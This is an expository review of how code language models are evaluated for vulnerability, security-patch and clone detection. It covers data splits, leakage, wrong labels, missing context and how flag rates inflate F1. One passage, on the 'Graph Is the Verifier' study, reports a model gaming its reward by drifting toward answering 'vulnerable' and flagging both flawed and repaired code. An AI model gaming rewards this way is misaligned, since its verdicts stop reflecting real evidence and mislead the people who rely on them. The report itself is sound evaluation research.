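A feature can leak the label even if it is available at prediction time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 datasets for recognizing commits that fix vulnerabilities. On a random split of the C and C++ commits, CodeBERT, a small language model for code, reached an F1 of 0.88 with both the commit message and the code change, 0.86 with the message alone, and 0.64 with the code change alone. The builders of several of these datasets had found security fixes by searching commit messages for keywords or vulnerability numbers, so a model that reads the message can partly reconstruct the labeling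 rule. It would do worse on quiet fixes, whose messages lack those terms.

### Which split fits which use

Random, cross-project and chronological splits each simulate a different use of a tool. Nie and colleagues explain this using the example of a developer who wants a model to write comments for her code.

If a developer has commented half of her methods and wants the model to do the rest, it can learn from her own project, and a random split is a reasonable test. If her project has no comments, the model has to learn from other people's code, which calls for a cross-project split. If she installs a model today and uses it on the methods she writes over the next year, the test should use a chronological split, in which the training data ends before the test data begins. Nie and colleagues consider this last use the most realistic. Of the 18 earlier papers they reviewed, 15 used random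 splits, four used cross-project splits and none used chronological ones.

To compare the splits, they collected dated Java methods from popular GitHub projects. The chronological split used code from before 2019 for training, 2019 for validation and 2020 for testing. They removed exact copies of training items from the test sets and trained every model on 50,879 examples. For each pair of splits, they tested on the items the two test sets shared, so only the training data differed.

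For comment writing, the best model scored 58.1 BLEU after training on a random split and 14.1 after training on other projects. It reproduced the original comment exactly in 41.1% of cases with the random split and in 1.7% with the cross-project split. Comments within a project are probably so repetitive that most of the model's success comes from having seen others from the same project. Splitting by date made much less difference. On the items shared by the random and chronological splits, the model scored 65.6 with the random split and 56.3 with the chronological one.

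The choice of split also changed which model was better at naming methods. The table gives F1 scores in percent, and only scores on the same test items are directly comparable.

| Test items shared by | Training split | code2vec | code2seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and cross-project | Random | 57.9 | 46.5 |
| | Cross-project | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Random and chronological | Random | 63.7 | 46.9 |
| | Chronological | 56.2 | 42.9 |
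| Cross-project and chronological | Cross-project | 13.0 | 28.8 |
| | Chronological | 53.9 | 40.6 |

code2vec won whenever the model had trained on the same projects, and code2seq won when it had not. The reason is how they produce a name. code2vec picks a complete name from its training data, which works well when a project reuses its names. code2seq builds a name word by word, so it can produce one that it has never seen. Neither ranking is wrong, and a team should choose according to whether it can train the model on its own code.

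Also removing near-duplicates left the main findings unchanged, so the results did not depend on leftover copies. But the chronological split kept earlier code from the same projects in training, so its scores don't apply to future code in a new project. Testing that case requires splitting the data by both project and date, which Nie and colleagues suggest but did not try.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

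Recent vulnerability benchmarks show similar drops. For *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) trained four models on about 30,600 Java methods divided in several ways. Their chronological split trains on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and tests on those from July 2023 onward. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Random | Cross-project | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
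| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

DeepSeek-Coder came last on the random split and first on the chronological one. CodeBERT scored zeros because none of its probabilities reached the usual cutoff of 0.5, so it labeled every method safe. It needed a lower cutoff, but it ranked the methods about as well as UniXcoder on the cross-project test, with a PR-AUC of 0.347 compared with 0.346.

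A benchmark can also separate the causes by giving each its own test group. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) first set aside whole projects, then took later vulnerabilities from the rest. The data contain equal numbers of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. CodeBERT reached 57.4% on later vulnerabilities and 51.7% on unseen projects. With only about 240 and 300 functions in these groups, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4 points, so it is uncertain which group is harder. The drop from familiar code is clearer, as CodeBERT classified both versions correctly in 39.5% of familiar pairs but only 19.8% of later pairs and 18.9% of pairs from unseen projects.

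Larger models may depend less on knowing the project, though the evidence is thin. Loose and colleagues found that keeping related projects together lowered CodeBERT's F1 on code changes from 0.64 to 0.53. On a smaller dataset, the F1 of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. But with false alarms limited to 0.5%, the share of security fixes it missed rose more, from 86% to 95%.

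These results all concern models trained on the benchmark's own training set. For a general-purpose model that is prompted without being trained on that set, the relevant date is the cutoff of its general training data.

### What stricter splits cost

Stricter splits leave less data. Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and many more safe ones. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) split it by project, kept one function per commit and dropped functions that its analysis tool could not process, which left 1,122 functions. If a tenth of those form the test set, a model that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish models whose accuracy differs by two or three points.

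Kang and colleagues had a similar problem. Counting only new warnings reduced their test data from 15,695 warnings to 2,615 and left one project with four. Training data can shrink too. The chronological test set in JavaVulBench takes up about 40% of all the methods, so the models' scores may be lower partly because they had fewer examples to learn from.

Cross-project scores also depend on which projects are in the test set. In the main collection that Loose and colleagues used, three quarters of the commits come from 35 of the 1,341 projects, so moving one large project can change the result. They made three random splits and three grouped ones. For CodeT5-Large, another language model for code, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.01 across the random splits and 0.04 across the grouped ones. A single cross-project score is therefore less reliable than a single random-split score, even though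 it estimates something more useful.

Chronological splits have a further problem, because the kind of code in a dataset changes over time. When Loose and colleagues split the same collection by date, CodeBERT's F1 was only 0.43. To find out why, they moved a fixed-size window through the commits in date order, training a new model at each position. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window advanced. Over the same period, more of the test commits came from projects absent from training, and fewer were security fixes.

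The second change can lower F1 by itself. Suppose a detector always finds 60% of security fixes and wrongly flags 20% of other commits. If 32% of the commits are security fixes, its F1 is 0.59. If only 15% are, its F1 is 0.44, although the detector hasn't changed. Loose and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the dataset explains most of the drop, and that the dataset can't show how well a detector performs as time passes. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) argues for testing on vulnerabilities disclosed after the training data ends. Such a test measures the effect of time only if the mix of projects and the share of vulnerable code stay roughly the same before and after that date.

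## Can the right answer be read from the fragment alone?

Even if the training and test data are split perfectly, a model can work out the answer only if the fragment contains enough information. Risse and colleagues argue that in vulnerability detection it usually doesn't. Whether a function makes a program vulnerable depends on context outside it, such as the values its callers pass, the results of the functions it calls, and the program's type definitions and build settings.

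### A division that may or may not crash

Their main example comes from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. One of its functions cuts a block of data into equal parts. A simplified version looks like this:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
        return ERROR;   // not an even split
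    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

Both `%` (remainder) and `/` divide by `num_splits`, so the program crashes if a caller passes zero. DiverseVul labels the original function "vulnerable". If every caller rejected zero before calling it, the same code would be harmless. A model that reads only the function's text must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

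Researchers who build conventional analysis tools already account for this. They often give a function a precondition, a statement of what its callers must guarantee. Here the precondition would be that `num_splits` is not zero.

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found the same conflict in Juliet, a collection of artificial programs for testing security tools. A quarter of its functions had an exact copy with the opposite label. Some were helper functions that write to a buffer without a check, which is dangerous only if the caller passes certain values. When they removed the conflicting copies labeled "not vulnerable", the Matthews correlation coefficient of the LineVul detector rose from 0.91 to 0.999.

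### How often outside code matters

Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found that 88% use the single-function question. Its use has grown, reaching 95% of the papers from 2024. To find out how often the question has an answer, they drew 100 random functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently read each function, the commit that changed it and any public report of the flaw, which took them more than 150 hours.

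The researchers first decided whether each function was really the source of a vulnerability. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed only 39 functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul as the source of a vulnerability. They then considered whether a reader could identify the flaw from the function's code alone, and concluded that for all 151 the reader would need information from outside the function.

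In 73 cases, the right answer depended on the behavior of another function that the fragment called. In 64, it depended on what callers could pass in. The other 14 depended on global variables and settings, type definitions, or the system the program ran on.

*VULPO* (2025) gives an example of the most common kind. A Linux kernel function calls a helper to create a piece of text, then uses the result without checking that it exists. The helper returns nothing if memory runs out, but this is clear only from the code of a second function that the helper calls. The small language model Qwen3-4B consistently judged the kernel function safe when given only that function. When the researchers added the code of the other two functions, the missing check could be identified as a flaw. However, an experienced kernel developer might already know that this helper can fail, and a model's general knowledge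 could sometimes replace the missing code in the same way when the functions are widely used.

The result of 151 out of 151 is therefore probably too high. One of the reviewers' rules also raised it. If developers could have fixed a flaw in either a function or its caller, the reviewers counted only the called function as vulnerable. Whether such a function is dangerous depends on its callers, so the rule favored cases that need context.

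*Graph Is the Verifier* reports a lower estimate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the code of 138 vulnerable functions with a summary of each confirmed flaw, and judged that 99 of them (71.7%) required evidence from outside the function. Of those 99, 60% needed evidence from a called function and 19% from a caller's checks. If the true rate were 71.7%, the chance of finding 151 such cases in a row would be practically zero, so the two studies must differ in their data or their standards. Knowing the flaw in advance may have made some functions look easier to judge than they are. Even so, both studies found that most vulnerable functions need outside context.

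Risse and colleagues also examined 90 functions labeled "not vulnerable", 30 from each dataset. For each one, they tried to invent a program in which it would be dangerous, and they succeeded for 82. This is weaker evidence, because many C functions will crash if a caller passes them an invalid memory address. It shows that a function's text rarely guarantees safety, but it doesn't measure how often real programs contain such callers.

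### How a security fix produces wrong labels

About half of the 300 functions labeled "vulnerable" were not the source of any vulnerability, mainly because the labeling rule applies to every function that a security fix changes.

Suppose a function writes past the end of a buffer because it isn't given the buffer's size. A developer fixes it by adding the size as a new argument. Every function that calls it now has to pass that argument, so the same commit may edit ten callers. The dataset then contains 11 "vulnerable" functions, although only one had the flaw.

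Risse and colleagues sorted the wrong labels by cause. The percentages are shares of the wrong labels in each dataset.

| Cause of the wrong label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit did not fix a vulnerability | 13 (21%) | 27 (54%) | 1 (3%) |
| The function changed only to fit the real fix | 29 (48%) | 19 (38%) | 23 (66%) |
| The change had nothing to do with the fix | 19 (31%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (31%) |

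The third group includes new comments and changes in spacing. Devign found candidate commits by searching for security-related words and had experts check them, yet more than half of its wrong labels came from commits that did not fix a vulnerability. DiverseVul started from security trackers and had only one such error, but many from the other two causes. Better sources help find the right commits, but they do not identify which of the changed functions contained the flaw.

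Croft and colleagues had earlier checked 70 "vulnerable" functions from each dataset they studied. They judged 54.3% of the BigVul labels and 80% of the Devign labels correct, compared with 39% and 47% in the later review. Chance could explain part of the BigVul gap, but not the 33-point gap on Devign, where the standard error is about 7 points.

Risse and colleagues suggest that the earlier study, by Croft and colleagues, used a looser standard, and this explanation holds up. Its reviewers accepted a label if the change was relevant to the reported flaw, and they counted unclear cases as correct. For example, they could accept a function that merely called the vulnerable one, while the later reviewers accepted only the vulnerable function. Risse and colleagues also suggest, mistakenly, that the earlier study included functions labeled "not vulnerable", whose labels are more often right.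 Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labeled "vulnerable".

The two teams also seem to have disagreed about which Devign commits fixed vulnerabilities. In the earlier sample, about five of the 70 labels came from commits judged not to fix a vulnerability, compared with 27 of the 100 in the later one. Devign's commits often have no public vulnerability report, so a reviewer may have to decide from a short message whether a bug was a security problem.

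Wrong labels also affect what a model learns. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on the original labels and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these were originally labeled "vulnerable", so every function the model flagged counted as correct. With the corrected labels, its precision on BigVul fell by 50%. Since about 46% of the functions in that sample had wrong labels, the model must have flagged these at least as readily as the truly vulnerable ones, which means it had learned to predict the labels, including their errors.

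The "not vulnerable" labels are harder to check, since no reviewer can prove that a function has no flaw. In BigVul, the same function sometimes appears first as "not vulnerable" and later as "vulnerable", because nobody had reported the flaw when the first copy entered the dataset. These cases are rare, but they include only flaws that someone eventually found.

### BigCloneBench and the wrong question

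Missing context is less of a problem in clone detection, because a programmer can often tell what two methods do by reading them. The problem with BigCloneBench is that many researchers use its labels to measure something other than what the labels record.

As described earlier, software paired any two methods that human judges had found to do the same job. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the judges' instructions allowed a method to count even if it also did unrelated things. One method that uploads a file to a server counted as both "copy file" and "connect to FTP server", so the software labeled it a clone of every other method in either group. For "copy file" alone, 3,084 methods and six model examples produced almost 4.8 million "true" clone pairs, and nobody checked the pairs themselves.

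This matters most for pairs that share less than half of their lines or tokens, which make up 95% of the benchmark's true clones. Many researchers use these pairs to test whether a model can recognize code that looks different but does the same thing. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 of them and found that both methods had the same main purpose in only 27. After adjusting for the size of each job's group, they estimated that 93.9% of such pairs are mislabeled. Even if every pair on which they initially disagreed were a real clone, the figure would be 84.4%.

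These estimates depend on counting two methods as a match only if they have the same main purpose. Counting any shared step would produce more matches. Some labels would still be wrong, because both reviewers found that 219 of the 779 sampled methods did not do the job in question at all. One method labeled "transpose a matrix" calculated distances between points.

BigCloneBench also leaves some pairs unlabeled. It labels a pair "not a clone" only if one method is a model example of a job and the judges rejected the other for that job. Two rejected methods have no label as a pair, although they may be clones of each other. Two methods that passed for different jobs have no label either. At least 77 of the "copy directory" methods call a method named `copyFile`, so some of them could reasonably match a "copy file" method.

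Some later researchers nevertheless treated all pairs from different jobs as non-clones. The version of BigCloneBench in CodeXGLUE has 1,170,339 negative pairs, about four times as many as the original, and the source of the extra pairs is unclear. A model that correctly recognized a clone among these negative pairs would lose points.

BigCloneBench's builders designed it to measure how many known clones a conventional tool finds, not for this other use. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used the dataset and found that the wrong labels could weaken the claims of 128. They call the practice misuse, but they don't conclude that all 128 papers are wrong. Some also tested their methods on other data, and a model trained on correct labels might do well.

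### High scores from word counts

If most functions don't contain enough information and many labels are wrong, high scores on these datasets need an explanation. Risse and colleagues tested whether a model could score that high without information about how a program works. They reduced each function to counts of how often each word appears, which discards the order of the words and therefore the program's structure. They then trained a gradient boosting classifier, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on those counts. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

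The table compares its F1 scores with the best published ones. The last column gives the F1 of a program that labels every function "vulnerable", calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published method | Word counts only | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | about 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

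The most striking result is on BigVul, where a classifier that cannot distinguish a check before a dangerous operation from one after it scored within 0.10 of the best published method. Copied code is probably not the main reason, since Croft and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates from BigVul barely changed LineVul's score.

Devign's F1 scores are less informative, because nearly half of its functions are labeled "vulnerable" and a program can score about 0.64 without reading any code. Accuracy is a better measure there. The word-count classifier reached 63%, compared with about 68% for the best published method and a little over 50% for always choosing the more common label. On DiverseVul, the classifier barely did better than always answering "vulnerable". That dataset may contain fewer shortcuts, or this classifier may have been unable to use them.

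The wrong labels make the BigVul scores look even stranger. If only 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct, a perfect detector would flag only those functions, so its recall against the labels would be 39%. Even with 100% precision, its F1 would be 2 × 0.39 / 1.39 = 0.56. With the 54.3% estimate from Croft and colleagues, it would be 0.70. If the test set has similar errors, a perfect detector would score below the word-count classifier, and a model could reach 0.96 only by also reproducing many of the wrong labels.

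The classifier must therefore have learned some spurious features, meaning properties that predict the label in the dataset but don't make a function vulnerable. For instance, a function might be more likely to change during a security fix because it is long or belongs to a project with many reported flaws. But word counts can also contain real evidence. A function that copies memory has more opportunity to overflow a buffer than one that doesn't, and the name of the copying operation is enough to identify such a function.

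The experiment shows that high scores on BigVul are possible without program structure, but not that the published models work this way, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, yet they also call spurious features the only plausible explanation. Showing that a particular model relies on such features would require changing them in its input and measuring the effect.

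In clone detection, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe a 2022 experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which a simple model that compared only the names in two methods did about as well as three leading neural networks on BigCloneBench. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral ones, the networks' F1 scores fell by 16% to 27%. Some of this drop is hard to interpret because the labels were unreliable. The labeled pairs in the full dataset are also mostly clones, so a program that calls every pair a clone gets an F1 of 98.4%.

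### What a reviewer can do with partial evidence

A function's text can be useful even though it is not enough to determine whether the function is vulnerable. Doctors order tests based on symptoms that do not prove a disease, and a security reviewer can similarly use a warning that is often wrong.

Suppose 1% of all functions in a project are vulnerable, but 10% of those that divide by an unchecked argument are. A detector that flags these functions helps a reviewer even if it never sees their callers, because 100 flagged functions will contain about ten vulnerable ones, while 100 chosen at random will contain about one. But in a yes-or-no test, the most accurate answer for each of these functions is "not vulnerable", since that is right 90% of the time. A yes-or-no answer hides the difference between a 1% risk and a 10% risk, which is what the reviewer needs to know.

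This defense of function-level detection works only if the 10% figure holds in the code where people will use the detector. About 4.5% of BigVul's functions are labeled "vulnerable", compared with nearly half of Devign's, mostly because the builders collected them differently. A probability learned from either dataset may be badly wrong in an ordinary project.

Marcel Böhme, who co-wrote the original critique, has since developed this idea with Junming Liu in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026). They use a language model to list what a function's developer seems to have assumed and when each assumption would fail. In one case, a login function returned the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that attackers could not discover who had an account. But it processed the password, which was slow, only if the user existed, so an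 attacker could still find out by timing the response.

The CREED method was tested on 50 recent vulnerabilities in ten programming languages. A report counted as correct if its explanation matched the vulnerability's known cause and the conditions for exploiting it. CREED explained 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities (78%) from the function alone, ten percentage points more than the best alternative. It produced 7.9 reports for each vulnerability it explained, compared with 11.3 for that alternative.

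This result is compatible with the earlier finding that function-level verdicts need context, because CREED reports the conditions under which a function would be dangerous and leaves a person to check whether they occur. How much work that checking takes is still uncertain. CREED produced roughly 300 reports for 50 functions known to have a flaw, or about six per function. At that rate, a project with 20,000 functions would produce about 120,000 reports. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real problems, so 7.9 is an upper limit on the effort per useful report in this test, but it isn't an estimate for a whole project.

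### Better questions to put in a benchmark

Risse and colleagues propose several replacements for the yes-or-no question. The smallest change is to let a model abstain when the function does not contain enough information. A careful model would then abstain on almost every function by their count, but could still decide about 28% of the vulnerable ones by the estimate in *Graph Is the Verifier*. Another option is to classify whole files or modules, which contain more of the relevant code, but a warning about an entire file leaves the reviewer with much more code to search.

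A benchmark could also provide the whole repository. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul all record the commits their functions came from, so researchers can recover the surrounding code. But adding that code won't make the scores valid if models can still do well by ignoring it. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) also reports that adding context naively does not overcome the limits of function-level detection.

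*Graph Is the Verifier* reports training a model that could look up callers, called functions and the paths that data takes between them. Access to the right evidence was not enough, because the model could still earn rewards by guessing. When it was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it drifted toward answering "vulnerable" and flagged both the flawed and the repaired version of a function in 31.7% of pairs. This fell to 19.0% when the reward also depended on citing the relevant code and naming the type of flaw.

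The most demanding proposals require the model to show how the flaw arises. The model could write a small program in which the function is dangerous, which a reviewer could compare with the real one. Or it could write a test that triggers the flaw in the real program. For the division example, the test would have to make an existing caller pass zero. A crash would show that the surrounding code lets zero reach the function. If no one can produce such a test, the function may be safe, or the right input may be hard to find.

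## What happened to vulnerability-detection scores on cleaner data?

Scores fell sharply. In the best-known case, a model that had an F1 of 68% on BigVul scored at best 18% on PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding and colleagues built in 2024 to avoid copied functions, wrong labels and training on code newer than the test code. The two datasets differ in several ways, so the drop doesn't measure leakage alone. Later studies found that a model can get a respectable F1 on clean data while giving the same answer for almost every function.

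### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues began by checking older datasets for copies. They searched each training set for functions identical to the vulnerable ones in the test set, ignoring spacing and line breaks.

| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions with a copy in training |
|---|---|
| CVEFixes | 18.9% |
| BigVul | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% |
| Devign (CodeXGLUE version) | 0.6% |

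CVEFixes, like BigVul, comes from public vulnerability records. Deduplication had already removed functions with identical hashes from DiverseVul, but the hashes included formatting, so copies with different spacing remained.

For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged the security commits from BigVul, CVEFixes, DiverseVul and a similar dataset called CrossVul. They left out Devign because many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then removed duplicates in three steps:

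1. Strip the spaces, tabs and line breaks from each changed function, both before and after the commit.
2. Hash the two versions, and discard the function if the hashes match, since only its formatting changed.
3. Keep one function for each hash in the whole collection.

By this standard, no vulnerable function in the PrimeVul test set has an exact copy in the training set. Near-duplicates can still remain. For example, the two `countOpen` functions shown earlier would both stay, because one has a comment and the other has an extra pair of braces.

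To avoid labeling every changed function "vulnerable", the researchers used two stricter rules. A function gets the label if it meets either one:

- **OneFunc:** it is the only function that the security commit changed.
- **NVDCheck:** the description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog, names the function. It also counts if the description names the file and the commit changed no other function there.

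In the earlier example, a commit repairs one function and edits its ten callers. OneFunc rejects all 11 functions. NVDCheck keeps the flawed function if its name appears in the database, and the ten callers never get a false "vulnerable" label.

The researchers checked 50 functions from each rule by hand and judged 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. With the same method, they judged only 24% of Devign's labels correct. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a later audit, also suggests that PrimeVul's labels are more accurate. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent run the code of each function labeled "vulnerable" and try to trigger a flaw. The agent confirmed 92.2% of these functions in PrimeVul, 55.7% in DiverseVul and 40.5% in BigVul. Zhang and Chen reviewed 100 of the PrimeVul confirmations without seeing the agent's decisions and agreed with 91.

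The stricter rules also skew the dataset toward flaws that developers fixed in a single function, and leave out many that span several functions.

PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions from 755 projects. Its chronological split keeps all functions from a commit together. The test set, taken from the newest commits, has 695 vulnerable functions out of 25,911, or 2.7%.

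### Limiting the false alarms

Most trained detectors score each function and flag those above a cutoff. F1 puts no limit on false alarms, so Ding and colleagues choose a cutoff that flags at most 0.5% of the safe functions, then report the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses.

In a project with 20,000 functions, this limit allows about 100 false alarms, compared with the roughly 700 that NatGen would have raised in the earlier example.

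The new measure can reverse a ranking. StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, had the highest F1 of the five models that Ding and colleagues trained and tested on BigVul. At the 0.5% limit, it missed 69.1% of the vulnerable functions. CodeGen2.5, which is about the same size, had a slightly lower F1 (67.3%) but missed only 61.7%.

The 0.5% limit is a judgment about how many false alarms developers will tolerate, and Ding and colleagues accept that other teams might choose a different limit. The measure also requires a score with an adjustable cutoff, so it doesn't suit a chatbot that only writes "yes" or "no".

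### StarCoder2's three scores

Ding and colleagues trained one copy of StarCoder2 on BigVul and tested it on both BigVul and PrimeVul. They trained and tested another copy on PrimeVul.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | F1 | Missed at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% | 69.14% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% | 96.83% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% | 89.64% |

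Accuracy is again misleading, because a program that calls every PrimeVul function safe would score 97.3%, more than either copy of the model. The F1 of 3.09% is lower than the 5.2% a program would get by flagging every function as vulnerable.

Training on PrimeVul helped, but not enough to make the detector useful. At the 0.5% limit, it would find about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms. The other four models did about as badly, with F1 scores between 19.6% and 21.4% after training on PrimeVul. Giving vulnerable functions more weight in training raised F1 somewhat, but the model still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions at the limit.

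### Why the fall has no single cause

The gap between 3.09% and 18.05% comes from the training data, because the test set is the same. The larger gap, between 68.26% and 18.05%, is harder to explain because several things changed at once. PrimeVul has fewer duplicates, more accurate labels, a split by date and a smaller share of vulnerable functions.

Class balance also lowered F1 in the earlier example of security fixes, and its effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a detector always finds 70% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 functions when 4.5% are vulnerable, as in BigVul, and when 2.7% are, as in PrimeVul's test set.

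| Share vulnerable | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 315 | 135 | 191 | 62% | 0.66 |
| 2.7% | 189 | 81 | 195 | 49% | 0.58 |

F1 falls by 0.08 in this example, but the size of the drop depends on which version of BigVul is the starting point. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) describes a version in which 10,900 of 188,636 functions, or nearly 6%, are vulnerable, which would give a starting F1 of 0.69. Class balance therefore explains a drop of roughly 0.08 to 0.11 in this example, while StarCoder2's F1 fell by 0.50.

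Exact copies in the training data probably raise scores by only a few points. If a model finds 70% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions, including all of the 12.7% with a copy in training, its recall on the rest is (0.70 − 0.127) / 0.873, or about 66%. Near-duplicates and functions from the same commit could add to the effect, but Croft and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates from BigVul barely changed LineVul's score.

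Copies can matter much more in other datasets. *R+R* (Yadav and Wilson, 2025) studied VulRepair, a model that writes repairs for vulnerable functions. Its dataset combines BigVul and CVEFixes, which overlap, and about half of the distinct test items also appeared in training. VulRepair's reported accuracy of 44% fell to 13% when the researchers removed those items from the test set, and to 9% when they removed them from the training set instead.

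Detectors scored much lower on BigVul when its wrong labels were corrected. Zhang and Chen took detectors trained on the original labels and, without retraining them, scored them against corrected ones. They counted a function as safe if the agent had found evidence against its "vulnerable" label, and left out the undecided cases. LineVul's F1 fell from 0.855 to 0.594, and CodeT5's fell from 0.884 to 0.610.

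LineVul found about the same share of vulnerable functions as before, but its precision dropped from 91% to 47% because many functions it had correctly flagged under the old labels were relabeled as safe and now counted as false alarms. When Zhang and Chen left the relabeled functions out of the test, its F1 was 0.785. Most of the drop therefore came from the relabeled functions, and the rest from other changes to the test set.

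Better labels don't explain the whole drop in scores either. CodeT5 reached an F1 of 0.705 after retraining on the corrected BigVul labels, while Ding and colleagues' version scored only 0.197 on PrimeVul. That gap can't be divided precisely between causes because the two teams used different setups. Even on the original BigVul labels, the first team's CodeT5 scored 0.884 and Ding and colleagues' scored 0.649.

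Ding and colleagues did not report results for a random split of PrimeVul, which would have helped isolate the effect of dates. Their experiment shows that a high BigVul score is poor evidence of skill on newer, better-labeled code, but not how much of that score came from leakage.

### The pair test

PrimeVul also includes 5,480 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so features such as the project's naming style or the function's general purpose can't distinguish them. The model judges each version separately, without knowing that they form a pair. There are four possible outcomes:

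- **Right:** it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.
- **Both flagged:** it calls both versions vulnerable.
- **Both cleared:** it calls both versions safe.
- **Reversed:** it clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

Only the first outcome earns credit. The table shows results for the 564 test pairs, including those from two ways of prompting GPT-4, which the researchers did not train on PrimeVul.

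| Model | Right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, shown two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing. That is true of the share of pairs it got right, but its answers suggest a slight ability to tell the two versions apart. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4 gave the two versions different answers in about 120 pairs, and 73 of those were correct rather than reversed. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 scored below random guessing mainly because it usually gave both versions the same answer.

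A pair test does not make up for a flawed dataset. StarCoder2, when trained and tested on BigVul, got 35.2% of pairs right and reversed the labels in only 2.2%, far better than it did on PrimeVul.

### How the flag rate drives F1

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested whether the choice of metric explains why published scores for similar models differ so much. They ran seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, through commercial interfaces on five published pair benchmarks, one of which was PrimeVul. They also built a pooled set of 5,705 C and C++ pairs and tested the seven models and 61 smaller open ones on 1,000 of these.

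Every model received the same prompt, which asked it to put its verdict on the first line and give a short justification. The researchers asked about each function three times and took the majority answer.

They compared the results with a program that ignores the code and flags each function independently with probability p. It flags the vulnerable version with probability p and clears the repaired version with probability 1 − p, so it gets both right with probability p(1 − p). It is equally likely to get both wrong.

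Half of the functions in a pair test are vulnerable, so this program's precision is 0.5 and its recall is p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × p / (0.5 + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p).

| Probability of flagging (p) | Pairs right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 almost quadruples F1, although the program still flags functions at random. This happens because the test is balanced. On PrimeVul's full test set, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable, flagging every function gives an F1 of 5.2%.

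The real models followed a similar pattern. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions. Its correlation with the share of pairs it got right was only 0.16, which is not clearly different from zero. These are the results for five of the models on the 1,000 pooled pairs:

| Model | Right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
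|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, but its score was only 0.005 higher than the score for flagging every function. It flagged 93.0% of the vulnerable functions and 83.8% of the repaired ones. Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1 and got more than twice as many pairs right.

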